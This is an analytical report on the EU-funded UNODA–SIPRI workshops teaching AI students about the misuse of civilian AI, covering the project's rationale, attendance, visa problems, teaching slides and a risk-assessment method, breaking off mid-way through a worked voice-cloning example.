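# The UNODA–SIPRI workshops on responsible AI for peace and security for AI students

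## What the workshops were meant to do: the founding documents

The workshops on "Responsible AI for Peace and Security" were two-day courses for master's and PhD students in artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and related fields. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) scheduled four of them, all in European cities, between November 2023 and November 2024. It worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the European Union funded the workshops. They covered how people can misuse peaceful AI research in ways that threaten international peace and security, and what researchers can do to make that harder.

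UNODA is the part of the UN Secretariat that works on disarmament, including education about it. SIPRI, founded in 1966 and based just outside Stockholm, is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. The workshops were part of a larger project that the two ran together, "Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security". The documents behind the EU's approval of that project in autumn 2022 give the reasons for holding the workshops. The main one is *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), a ten-page project document from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service.

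Civilian AI means AI research and products made for non-military purposes. An example from the project document is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, so that the fakes keep improving.

A technology is dual-use if it serves peaceful purposes and can also serve military or harmful ones. The Islamic State group (ISIS), for example, turned some recreational drones into weapons in Syria. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have civilian purposes. Arms control specialists now usually use it for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Others use it more broadly,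 for anything with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary one that its makers did not intend. Only this broader sense covers political disinformation.

The project's phrase "diversion and misuse" refers to people obtaining civilian AI that was not intended for them and using it to cause harm. For example, propagandists might use a generative adversarial network to make deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) for a disinformation campaign. Responsible innovation means looking for the possible harms of research or a product while making it, and changing the work or its release to reduce them. In the deepfake example, researchers might publish their paper on the network but withhold the trained model.

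### The case for starting with students

The argument for the project takes up little more than a page of the project document. It begins with the European External Action Service's claim that, because AI is an enabling technology with many general uses, certain actors could "(relatively easily)" obtain and repurpose civilian AI. The Service gave two examples, ISIS drones and deepfakes, but no sources. The ISIS drones are a real case, but they come from what the Service called the related field of robotics. They show that armed groups convert consumer hardware, but not that a trained model or a dataset is easy to convert. The deepfake example does concern AI, but the Service named no incident.

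Better evidence from other sources has made the claim about repurposing much stronger than it was in 2022. Charles Ovink, the UNODA official responsible for the project, cited one case in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank. In 2022 researchers revealed that they had taken a machine-learning model meant to predict toxicity, so that drug developers could avoid it, and adapted it to design toxic molecules. It suggested 40,000 in six hours. For people who already had the model and the skill, the step from peaceful to harmful use was short, though a list of molecules is not a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues add cases from after the project began. In 2023 a fake audio clip of a Slovak party leader apparently discussing electoral fraud spread in the last days before a parliamentary election (whether it changed the result is still disputed). In August 2025 the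 AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to run parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to ask.

The Service next explained why states would struggle to contain the problem by the usual means. Algorithms and data are intangible and change fast, which makes their spread hard to control, and the people and equipment needed to repurpose them are available all over the world. Private companies lead the research and need to protect their proprietary algorithms. The Service gave no evidence for these claims, although few people in the field would dispute most of them. The point about companies is less clear, because secrecy may keep regulators and outside researchers from examining a system but also keeps the system from people who would misuse it. The Service did not say which effect it thought larger. Boulanin and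 colleagues see a dilemma between open release, which can help malicious actors, and closed development, which can increase tension between countries that have the technology and countries that do not.

The case for teaching depends on a claim by the European External Action Service that people who work on civilian AI "remain too often unaware" of what the misuse of their work could mean for international security, or hesitate to join the arms control discussion. The Service cited no survey and gave no figure. The project document's only footnote supports a different claim, that tools for responsible innovation exist. It lists methods and initiatives for responsible AI, such as a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for assessing the effect of autonomous systems on human well-being.

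When the project started in April 2023, SIPRI announced that "prior research" by the two organisations had established the lack of awareness. UNODA's *ODA and SIPRI launch initiative on responsible innovation in AI* (2023) has the same sentence, but with "prior work" instead. Neither announcement cites a study. One likely candidate is SIPRI's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020), but it is about the military use of AI and how the arms control community could involve academia and industry in governing it.

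Five years after that report, with the workshops finished, Boulanin and colleagues still described their evidence on this point as anecdotal. It came from the student workshops and from interviews with small and medium-sized companies, and they came away thinking that understanding "remains superficial and uneven". Students often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security, in part because technical degrees rarely cover it. This is believable, and the three had met many students by then, but they were also assessing the premise of a project they ran. They report that most of the major AI companies, by contrast, have published safety frameworks that treat misuse as a priority. Whether or not the claim about "the civilian AI community" was accurate in 2022, by 2025 it fitted students and small firms better than the largest developers.

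The workshops were for students rather than the engineers who already build AI systems. According to the European External Action Service, earlier work by SIPRI and UNODA had "clearly identified" students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as central to any effective effort. At the launch, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI said that AI developers understand the technology best and so "can serve as a first line of defence", and Ovink said that building the skills of the next generation would have the broadest and most lasting effect. In his ORF essay, Ovink compared AI with the life sciences, where the misuse of peaceful research is a well-recognised problem, partly because scientists and arms control experts have a long history of contact. The comparison makes it reasonable to teach students about misuse, but it does not show that teaching students produced this recognition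 in the life sciences, and none of these texts offers evidence that students who learn about misuse make different choices at work.

This step is also in some tension with the earlier one about private companies. If companies lead AI development, most of these students will end up as employees, and somebody else will usually decide whether to release or withhold a model. Boulanin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that self-governance by the AI community will not be enough, because managing AI risk is a collective action problem that needs governments to set minimum standards. On that view, teaching is not enough by itself, but it can still be worth the money because somebody has to notice a risk before anyone can act on it.

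### Earlier trials with students

The project document refers to "prior smaller-scale pilot work" in which UNODA tried out ways of getting STEM students to think about the wider impact of their work and to talk to experts from other fields. It gives no name or date for the pilot. The best match is Responsible Innovation for a Secure Environment (RISE), a programme UNODA ran with its regional centre for Asia and the Pacific. RISE followed from the UN Secretary-General's promise, in his 2018 disarmament agenda, to work with scientists, engineers and industry on responsible innovation.

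According to UNODA's *Youth discuss how to innovate responsibly and ‘secure our common future’* (2020), RISE began online in June 2020 with four workshops for just over 30 students from three universities in Singapore. The students worked through scenarios, mapped their opinions on a shared online board and debated which technological and social problems should take priority. UNODA's *Students weigh security implications of emerging tech in new UN workshop series* (2020) adds that they voted with a live polling tool during the discussions.

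The programme had grown more ambitious by April 2021. According to UNODA's *Students pitch tech-based ideas for tackling peace and security challenges* (2021), over four days five student teams chose issues that concerned them and spent two hours questioning experts from seven organisations, including Microsoft and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The teams also developed proposals with help from mentors and pitched them to a panel.

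In a second forerunner, closer in content, UNODA and SIPRI taught postgraduate AI students from several countries online in the last week of April 2022, with funding from the Republic of Korea. UNODA reported that on the final day the students split into small groups, each with an expert facilitator, and assessed the risks of particular uses of AI. They used a model assessment tool to identify the risks, possible ways of reducing them, and the people outside the development team whom they should consult. Experts from four universities, in Brazil, France, Sweden and the United States, took part, and each university later had a professor on the Advisory Board named in UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*. That year the partners also tested teaching materials with young practitioners before publishing them as factsheets, slides and animated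 presentations, according to UNODA's *It’s a wrap! A year of responsible innovation in AI for disarmament* (2022).

By the time the EU considered the project, UNODA knew that it could recruit technical students for this subject and keep them working on scenarios for several days. Its accounts describe the activities and the students' enthusiasm but contain no measurements, so it is unclear whether the students learned anything lasting.

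### The Council's decision

The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs sent the proposal to the Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, on 26 October 2022. The Council approved it on 18 November in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269* (2022) (CFSP is the EU's common foreign and security policy). The Council's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022), drawn up three days earlier, sets out the terms.

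The project's objective is to support "greater engagement" of the civilian AI community in reducing the risks that diversion and misuse pose to international peace and security. The Council named two means: improving understanding of how decisions in developing and releasing AI affect those risks, and promoting responsible innovation methods. The policies that the Council cited as grounds include the EU's 2018 strategy against illicit firearms. In that strategy, "diversion" has its usual arms-trade meaning of weapons reaching people who should not have them, and the project applies the idea to software.

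The budget was EUR 1,782,285.71 for the whole project, including publications, industry meetings and a final report. The Council set no separate amount for the workshops, so the total can't be used to calculate a cost per student. The Decision was to run for 36 months from the date the European Commission signed a funding agreement with UNODA. UNODA was to carry out the work with SIPRI's support, under the responsibility of the High Representative.

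The Council also stated that the project's activities "are not intended to establish any new standards, principles or regulation", or to enter areas that belong to the member states. The workshops would therefore place no new obligations on students, their universities or their future employers. The Council would oversee and evaluate the project on the basis of quarterly joint reports from UNODA and SIPRI, so the organisations running the project would supply most of the evidence on how well it went.

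### The planned teaching

The project had three strands. The first was material for AI practitioners and teachers: a handbook, about ten podcast episodes and nine or ten blog posts. The second was teaching. The third was wider engagement, with up to nine online dialogues between experts from different fields, up to six roundtables with private companies, a public report and presentations to AI and arms control audiences. The workshops were to draw on the written material and show where it needed revision.

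For the teaching strand, the European External Action Service planned four regional workshops and one international one. An EU university and a "high-profile" university from another part of the world would help organise each regional workshop, and the four would cover Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. The pairing was meant to bring together students from inside and outside the EU, including students from the Global South. Teaching would be mainly in English, with some activities in other languages where feasible. The Service also wanted women's participation "encouraged and required" in all activities, and asked the organisers to remove obstacles for people with disabilities.

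The plan included educators as well as students. The regional workshops would mix lectures with interactive exercises on how someone might divert civilian research and how the researchers could prevent that. Educators would see activities they could repeat in their own courses. Four workshops can reach only a small number of students directly, so any large effect had to come from teachers reusing the format.

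The international workshop was to deal with that second stage. Educators and selected students from the participating universities would compare experiences, improve the exercises and work out how to spread them to other universities. They would also discuss how to support students in responsible AI once they had jobs. This is the closest the project document comes to addressing the problem of employees who see a risk but lack the authority to act on it. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes a two-day meeting of researchers, educators and students in New York in May 2025, which is the closest match to the planned international workshop.

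The Service had ambitious goals for a two-day course whose participants had mostly not yet started their careers. It expected them to leave able to use and promote the tools of responsible innovation. It also expected them to form a network that would promote the activities at professional conferences and provide technical expertise to negotiations between states, such as the talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms.

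The project document provides for surveys before and after the activities, by which their "short- and long-term value" "will be demonstrated". The wording implies that the result will be good. The Service set out no questions, no comparison group and no date for a later follow-up. Questionnaires on arrival and departure can show a change in what students know, or believe they know, over two days. But the long-term aim was for future engineers to recognise a risk in their own work and act on it, and testing that would require asking them years later.

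## Where the workshops were held and whom they reached: the event records

UNODA and SIPRI held the four workshops over about a year, each hosted by a local university in a different EU country.

| Workshop | Dates | Host | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö, Sweden | 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö University and Umeå University | 24 | 17 |
| Tallinn, Estonia | 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 | 13 |
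| Lisbon, Portugal | 6–7 June 2024 | Instituto Superior Técnico, University of Lisbon | 18 (eight women, ten men) | 11 |
| Brussels, Belgium | 20–21 November 2024 | AI Experience Centre, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) | No figure | No figure |

The numbers come from short news items that SIPRI posted after the workshops in Malmö (SIPRI, 2023), Tallinn (SIPRI, 2024) and Lisbon (SIPRI, 2024), and from matching items by UNODA. The two organisations agree on every figure they both give, but their items share so much wording that this is hardly independent confirmation. The three workshops had 60 participants in total.

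The Brussels workshop is less well documented than the others. As of March 2026, UNODA's project page had the call for students, with the date and place, but no report of the event, and SIPRI appears not to have published one either. In the *United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* for 2024, UNODA confirms that a workshop took place in Belgium that November but doesn't say how many people came. The Yearbook also dates the Portuguese workshop to May, which is wrong by a week or more. The available records account for 60 students across the series. If the Brussels workshop was about as large as the others, the total was roughly 80.

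The format of the Brussels event is also a little unclear. After Lisbon, UNODA announced that the "next and final workshop" would include sessions for educators, curriculum developers and the AI industry, but the call for Brussels invited only students. The educators seem to have had a separate two-hour roundtable, which the Brussels AI institute FARI describes in *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners*.

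The figure of 60 does not include the students who took the Korean-funded online workshops of April 2022. Those workshops are easy to confuse with this series because they belonged to a UNODA project with a similar name, "Responsible Innovation in AI for Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation".

### Who could apply

For Malmö, the organisers recruited through universities they already had links with. UNODA and SIPRI's *Call for students* (2023) covered a range of subjects that included mechanical engineering, but was open only to students from "associated universities". It did not list these universities, but the University of Tokyo posted the call, so it was presumably one of them.

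Applicants had to send SIPRI a letter of no more than one page by 30 August 2023, eleven weeks before the workshop. It had to cover their nationality, gender identity, education, research area, career goals and reasons for wanting to attend. The organisers said they would choose participants on motivation while also considering diversity of geography, gender, discipline and career plans. Students needed no prior knowledge of AI ethics or international security and would have no work to do outside the two days. The project paid for travel, accommodation and a group dinner.

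Participants who completed the workshop received a "certificate of thanks" from the United Nations. By the Brussels workshop, this had become a certificate of participation. Neither call mentions a test, so the certificate shows little more than attendance.

By the third workshop, the organisers had dropped the requirement that students come from an associated university. The Lisbon and Brussels calls were open to students at any university in Europe, Central and South America, the Middle East, Africa, Asia or Oceania. Both calls left out North America without explaining why. The omission is odd because the European External Action Service had planned one of the four workshops for that region. For the Brussels workshop, the organisers replaced the letter with an online form.

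Opening the call to most of the world made far more people eligible for the workshops, but how many could attend depended partly on timing. INESC-ID, a computing research institute that helped to host the Lisbon workshop, gave the registration deadline as 29 May, eight days before the start, in its notice *Educational Workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security (UNODA)*. A student in Hanoi or Damascus who applied in the last week of May would have had very little time to get a visa for Portugal. The organisers may have filled most of the places earlier and used the notice to find local students for the rest, but nothing they published shows whether they did.

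The project's premise was that people in civilian AI are too often unaware of the risks, so selecting students by motivation had a drawback. Students who volunteer for two days on the misuse of AI are probably more interested in the subject than their classmates, and choosing the most motivated widens that difference. The 60 students are therefore unlikely to be typical of AI students, although the organisers could hardly have avoided this with a voluntary course, and not requiring prior knowledge must have helped.

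UNODA and SIPRI did not publish the number of applications, so the selection rate is unknown. In the same Yearbook, UNODA did publish application numbers for some of its other programmes, such as the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, which had more than 2,400 applicants for 20 places in 2024. The reports on the AI workshops also omit the number of doctoral students and the participants' specialisms, universities and preferences for working in companies or academia. The organisers had asked for most of this information in the Malmö applications. The career preferences would have been especially useful, because the case for the workshops depends on students using what they learned when they develop AI.

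UNODA's event reports call the participants "young AI practitioners", and the Yearbook describes workshops "for AI practitioners around the world". Someone who read only the Yearbook could mistake the students for working engineers.

Only the Lisbon report includes figures on gender. Eight of the 18 participants were women (44 per cent), which is close to balance. Without figures for the other three workshops, there is no way to tell whether their organisers met the European External Action Service's demand to encourage and require women's participation.

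### Twenty-nine countries, unevenly spread

The reports on Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon name 29 countries. The total could be as high as 31, because SIPRI and UNODA both counted 17 countries at Malmö but both named only the same 15. China and India are the only countries named for all three workshops. In the table below, Egypt counts as Africa, Türkiye as the Middle East and Mexico as Latin America.

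| Region | Malmö | Tallinn | Lisbon | Different countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 7 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| East, South and South-East Asia | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Middle East | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| North America | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All named countries | 15 | 13 | 11 | 29 |

This is a wide spread for 60 people, with an average of about one and a half students per country at each workshop. At least 12 of the 29 countries are in the Global South, the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of those 12 are in Asia. The Latin American countries were Brazil, Ecuador and Mexico, and the reports name no Caribbean country.

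Africa is the least represented of the regions the project set out to reach. Egypt is the only African country named in the reports, and it appears only at Tallinn. That workshop had 18 students from 13 countries, so at most six came from Egypt, and more likely one or two. One of the two unnamed countries at Malmö might be African, and so might some of the students in Brussels, but neither would add much to Africa's representation.

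UNODA and SIPRI also do not explain what they mean by a participant's country, which could be nationality or place of study. SIPRI wrote that the Tallinn students "hailed from" 13 countries, which suggests nationality, and the Malmö applicants had to state their nationality. But eligibility depended on the university. This ambiguity makes it harder to explain why Japan is not among the countries named for Malmö, even though the University of Tokyo circulated the call. Perhaps nobody from Tokyo went, or Japan was one of the two unnamed countries, or the organisers listed a foreign student from Tokyo under another country.

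This affects any claim about global reach. If the lists show nationality, a Bangladeshi doctoral student at a Swedish university would be counted under Bangladesh, and the workshops might have drawn heavily on international students already living in Europe. The late deadline for Lisbon makes that a little more plausible, as does the presence of students from Syria and Iran, for whom travel to the EU is usually difficult. Such a group would still bring varied experience to a discussion, but it would do less to spread the subject to universities in the Global South, which was one of the plan's aims.

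### What changed from the plan

The event records do not show the planned pairing of an EU university with one from another region. Every host was in the EU, and the reports name no university from outside it as an organiser. Two universities helped organise the Malmö workshop, but both were Swedish. Students from other regions travelled to the workshops, and each workshop mixed students from several regions instead of concentrating on one.

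Mixing students from different regions had an advantage, because the misuse of AI crosses borders. The Tallinn workshop included students from China, Estonia, India, Iran and Singapore, a wider mix than a workshop for a single region would have offered.

The drawback shows in the numbers for each region. Compared with the four regions in the plan, Asia and the Pacific was well represented, with eight Asian countries and Australia. Latin America and the Caribbean had three countries, North America had the United States at Malmö, and Africa had Egypt. A workshop in Nairobi or Accra with even half its places for local students would probably have reached more Africans than the three documented workshops combined. It would also have let African lecturers watch the exercises, as the plan intended.

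UNODA had contacts outside Europe through its regional centres in Lomé, Lima and Kathmandu. In December 2024, the Lomé centre and the city's university brought together 100 young people, in person and online, for a conference on disarmament and arms control. UNODA had also run its earlier programme for students in Singapore with its Asian centre. The organisers have not publicly explained why they held all four AI workshops in the EU. Cost may have played a part, since SIPRI's staff are in Sweden and its experts led the teaching at Malmö.

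### Visas and the extension for the Global South

The closest thing to an official explanation came a year after Brussels. On 17 October 2025 UNODA asked for more time to finish the project, and the Council of the European Union agreed on 11 December. Its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) attributes the extension to "substantial challenges in ensuring appropriate diversity" in carrying out the project. The only cause it gives for these challenges is that visas for participants from the Global South had become harder to get.

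This admission is frank for a document of this kind, and it fits the gap in the attendance lists. But the Council does not say how many people failed to get a visa, where they came from or which events they missed. The Decision also covers the whole project, including the New York meeting of May 2025, for which many participants would have needed American rather than European visas. So it can't show how many students missed the four workshops for lack of a visa.

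The visa problem was partly a result of the organisers' decision to hold every workshop in the EU, which meant that most students living outside Europe needed a visa to attend. UNODA's biosecurity fellowship suggests that this obstacle was serious but manageable. In August 2024 the fellowship took young scientists from 17 countries of the Global South to Geneva for ten days. They had started online in March, so there were months to arrange the journey. A two-day workshop that took registrations until the week before left much less time for delays.

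The Council extended the project by three months, to 31 March 2026, without adding money. In return, UNODA was to hold an activity in a region of the Global South to spread the project's results and train people. The Council did not specify the region and described the audience as the "civilian AI and policy communities". That could include students, but it is a broader group than the workshops had served, so even a successful event might not have made up for the missing African and Latin American students. The Council adopted the Decision about three weeks before the project was due to end, which left UNODA less than four months to organise and hold the activity.

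There is no public record of whether the activity took place, where it was held or who attended. UNODA's project page had no report of it in March 2026, and neither UNODA nor SIPRI appears to have published one elsewhere. The last outreach that UNODA describes, in *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025), was a session at a robotics conference in Seoul on 27 September 2025 and a visit to Princeton University on 13 October. Both were for researchers and technical experts, took place outside the Global South, and came before the Council's decision. The activity may still have gone ahead, since the Brussels workshop did and has no public report either.

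## What the students were taught: the teaching material

UNODA and SIPRI set the same three learning aims for every workshop. Students were to learn how peaceful AI research can create risks for international peace and security, how they could prevent or reduce those risks through responsible research, and how they could help promote responsible AI more widely.

UNODA's reports contain less about the teaching. For Malmö, UNODA mentions only "interactive activities" and the presence of professors from the two host universities. The Tallinn report has the most detail. The organisers there ran interactive seminars and live polls, had the students do their own risk assessments, and set them a red-team and blue-team exercise. The Lisbon students also did risk assessments and a similar exercise.

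The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from military exercises and computer security, where the red team attacks and the blue team defends. In the workshops, the red team looked for ways to misuse a technology in a given scenario, and the blue team looked for ways to prevent it. People who have built something for a good purpose often struggle to imagine how it could be misused, and playing the attacker gives them a reason to try. AI companies usually use "red-teaming" in a more technical sense, to mean trying to make an actual model misbehave, but nothing in UNODA's reports suggests that the students attacked working systems. A scenario needs no equipment and suits a group with mixed specialisms, but it can't show whether an attack would succeed or a safeguard would work. UNODA has not described the scenarios, so it is hard to judge how realistic they were.

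### The model slides

The most detailed evidence of the teaching is UNODA's *Promoting responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* (2025), a set of 39 slides with the same title as the EU's project document. The slides date from December 2025, a year after the last workshop, and none of them mentions a particular workshop. UNODA's web page gives only their file name, which describes them as model material for capacity-building and engagement, so they are a template for other teachers. The material the students saw in 2023 and 2024 may have been different.

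It was probably similar, though. The slides have the workshops' title, "Responsible AI for Peace and Security", and similar learning goals. They also include questions to the audience followed by a promise to "unpack your answers", which fits the live polls in Tallinn. Some of the text seems to date from the period of the workshops. One slide gives Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, as an example of current rules (with a misprint in the number). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same slide lists ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems published in December 2023, a month after the Malmö workshop. The slide is therefore probably from 2024, and a teacher who used it unchanged today would be presenting a revoked order as current.

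The slides cover three sessions, on risk, governance and practice. Red-teaming appears only in a list of methods, so a teacher who wanted to repeat the Tallinn exercise would have to write the scenario.

### Kinds of effect and kinds of risk

The session on risk begins with pairs of opposites for describing the consequences of a technology. The slides don't define them, but the meaning is mostly clear. An effect is intended if the technology's maker was aiming for it and unintended otherwise. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse, the opposite of intended use, as deliberately using a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. A technology functions properly if it works as its makers designed it to and malfunctions if it doesn't.

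These distinctions are independent. When a propagandist clones a politician's voice, the software works as designed and the problem is misuse. When a translation system garbles a ceasefire message, it is being used as intended but malfunctions. A recommendation algorithm that promotes inflammatory posts because people click on them involves neither misuse nor malfunction, yet it can still cause unintended harm. Ordinary software testing looks for malfunctions, so it would catch only the bad translation.

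The other pairs are desired and undesired effects, expected and unexpected effects, and specific and systemic effects. The distinction between expected and unexpected effects matters most for responsibility, because a developer who expected a harm, even without intending it, has less excuse than one who could not have known. The slides are less clear about whose intentions count. They cite deepfakes and disinformation as an example of problems that can arise "even without hostile intent". That may be true of the people who build image generators, but the people who spread political deepfakes usually have hostile intent.

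The slides also widen the meaning of peace and security. The traditional concept was about states, their territory and the use of force between them. UNODA presents a "human-centric" concept, in which lasting peace is based on meeting people's needs and respecting their rights. Students then spend 15 minutes in groups of four or five finding examples of how AI could undermine peace and security in this wider sense. The broad definition makes it easier for a student of medical imaging, for example, to find a connection with the subject. It also makes the subject hard to separate from general AI ethics, since large-scale discrimination or job losses could also count as threats to peace and security.

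After the discussion, the slides describe two ways AI can lead to insecurity. Armed forces can adopt it for surveillance, command, logistics or the use of weapons. Civilian use in fields such as transport, health and entertainment can also create risks. The two are connected because AI is dual-use, meaning the same technology can serve civilian and military purposes.

The slides give two formulas for risk:

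- risk = likelihood × impact
- risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The three-factor version is common in work on natural disasters. The hazard is the harmful event, exposure is the number of people or things in its way, and vulnerability is how badly it would affect them. Because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them reduces the risk. For example, an earthquake of a given strength does less damage where buildings are sound. The slides give no scales or numbers for any of the factors, so students can use the formulas as reminders of what to ask but not to calculate a score.

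The likelihood of misuse is also harder to estimate than that of a component failure. Engineers can estimate how often a component fails from past failures, but a person who misuses AI chooses a target and reacts to safeguards. The slides do distinguish between security risks, which come from somebody's intention, and safety risks, which do not. They also include questions for students about who and what a risk affects, whether the harm is physical, digital or political, and whether it is a direct result or a later ripple effect.

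The session then sorts the risks into three classes by cause:

| Class | Meaning in the slides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unintended negative consequences of the intended use | A translation system garbles a ceasefire message |
| Misuse | Harmful use that the makers did not intend | A propagandist fakes a politician's voice |
| Structural | Disruptive or harmful effects on the wider environment | People stop trusting recordings in general |

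Boulanin and colleagues use the same classes, citing a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. One of their own examples of wider effects is the open release of very capable general-purpose models, which could change how countries compete over military AI. The classes can overlap, since enough separate cases of misuse, such as faked recordings, may add up to a structural problem for which no single developer is responsible.

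The slides cover all three classes and return to misuse at the end of the session. Students have to say whether someone could misuse work in their own field, what would make that easy or difficult, and whether the risk comes from decisions about development or about diffusion, meaning how the work reaches other people.

### Law and governance

The governance session seems to be for students who assume that nobody regulates AI. One slide has the question "Is AI Governance a Wild West?" and the answer "Not really".

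UNODA sorts the existing rules by legal force and by purpose. Hard law is binding, soft law is not, and self-regulation consists of rules that companies and professions set for themselves. Enabling measures help a technology develop and spread, for example through technical standards, while limiting measures restrict the development or use of certain technologies. Besides the executive order and the ISO standard, the slides list the EU's AI Act and standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as enabling. Their examples of limiting measures are export controls and parts of the AI Act. The Act fits both groups because it sets common rules for a market and also bans some practices. The slides don't explain which of these rules would bind a student's own project, so students depend largely on the teacher for that.

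The teaching material then lists reasons why governing AI is hard. Some are conceptual, such as the difficulty of defining AI and the many purposes one system can serve. Others are institutional, including slow decisions and uncertainty about which body should act. The political reasons include competition between great powers and the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

Boulanin and colleagues also describe how institutional boundaries hinder efforts to address the misuse of civilian AI. The diplomats who negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, largely left out the question of how people could turn civilian AI into weapons, because military matters were beyond its scope. The international talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on military development, so participants in both forums have a reason to leave civilian misuse to others.

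In the slides, UNODA says developers can help by contributing expertise, acting in their own work, and arguing publicly for better rules. According to the slides, the initiatives on civilian AI all call for developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks. The slides also present responsible innovation as a way of "by-passing geopolitical deadlock". A laboratory can withhold a model without waiting for a treaty, but this achieves little if another laboratory releases a similar model the next month. Boulanin and colleagues now want government standards to address this collective action problem.

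Governance takes up a large share of the written material as well. UNODA's resource page for the project, *Responsible AI and peace and security*, lists five pieces of teaching material by the two organisations, two of them with titles about governance. This seems a lot for a course meant to change how engineers work, although students need to know something about institutions to work out whom to tell about a risk.

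### The three steps of a risk assessment

The practical session sets out a method in three steps, which the slides describe as follows.

To map the risk, students ask what could go wrong in the development, diffusion, use or misuse of a technology. The slides suggest several techniques besides red-teaming. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree starts from one event and works forward. In the Delphi technique, experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The fishbone method sorts possible causes into categories on a diagram.

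**Assessing whether the risk is tolerable.** Researchers can accept the risk, mitigate it, avoid it by stopping the development, or transfer it. The slides describe acceptance as "unlikely" for risks to peace and security.

**Identifying means of intervention.** Students work out what they can do themselves and when they need to pass the problem on. Mitigations can be technical fixes, diffusion fixes or other fixes. The slides leave the entries under these headings blank, presumably for the class to fill in.

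In the slides, transferring a risk means taking the issue to somebody else, either horizontally, to peers and the research community, or vertically, to an institution, a government or lawmakers. In business, the term often means paying an insurer to bear the cost. Junior employees with no say over a release can at least raise a risk with others, but the slides don't cover what happens if a manager ignores them or a confidentiality agreement stops them from going further.

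The middle step is the weakest because it contains no threshold for what is tolerable. None of the steps covers the benefits of the research. Treating acceptance as unlikely is also odd, because mitigation rarely removes a risk completely, so researchers who go ahead are accepting whatever remains. A student who took the slide literally might conclude that almost any useful AI research should stop.

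### The handbook

The project's textbook is the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025). It came out on 31 July 2025, eight months after the Brussels workshop, so contrary to the original plan, none of the students in the series had the finished book. UNODA says the book resulted from developing and testing educational materials with AI practitioners since early 2023. This order may have been better for later readers, since the authors had taught the subject several times before they finished writing.

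The handbook is for teachers who want to add the subject to their courses and for people reading on their own. Its chapters on governance and practice follow the order of the sessions in the slides. UNODA's *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025) takes up 18 pages, and the how-to guide, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), the next 21.

UNODA's summary of the handbook, like the slides, emphasizes decisions about development and diffusion. Development includes the choice of training data and the safeguards in a system. Diffusion covers what researchers publish, whether they release the code or the trained model, and who they allow to use it. This division helps students because many researchers think of ethics as a matter of what they build and think less about how they share it. The summary also mentions that these decisions can create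 opportunities for peace and security, which the three steps in the slides omit.

Boulanin and colleagues observed in their November 2025 report that civil society's materials on responsible AI are mostly in English and rarely deal with peace and security, apart from issues like weapons. The handbook helps fill the gap in subject matter but does less about the language, since UNODA's page for it has only an English version.

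### A worked example: a voice generator

Suppose a university group has trained a model that copies a person's voice from a short recording. The group wants people who are losing their speech to illness to keep speaking in their own voice through a computer.

Mapping the risk means asking who might misuse the model and what harm they could do. Fraudsters and political propagandists are obvious candidates. For peace and security, the most relevant harm is a fake recording of a politician, as in the 2023 Slovak election. Boulanin and colleagues report that the clip appeared just after the start of a "silent period", when parties are supposed not to discuss the election in the media. The pro-European candidate quickly denied it was genuine, but it still spread widely, and he lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Nobody has firmly established whether Russia was directly involved in making it.

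In the slides' terms, this would be misuse of a system that works properly, and its direct effect would be political harm. It might later lead politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

The likelihood depends on which event the group is estimating. If anyone can download the model, somebody will almost certainly misuse it for something. A clip from this model is very unlikely to decide a national election, though the harm would be severe if it did. The group should also ask how much its model adds to the danger, because companies already sell voice cloning. A model no better than theirs would add little, while one that needed much less recorded speech would add more. Neither of the slides' formulas includes this comparison.

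The three-factor formula is more helpful in showing who can act. The hazard is a convincing fake, exposure is the number of voters who hear it, and vulnerability is high during a silent period because rebuttals are harder to broadcast. The group has some control over the hazard. Social media companies have more influence over exposure, and election authorities and journalists can reduce vulnerability.

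Accepting the risk as it stands would mean releasing everything, and avoiding it would mean leaving the patients without the tool. That leaves mitigation and transfer. The group might consider these measures:

| Decision | Possible measure | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Require the speaker to record a sentence of consent | Excludes patients who can no longer speak and have only old recordings |
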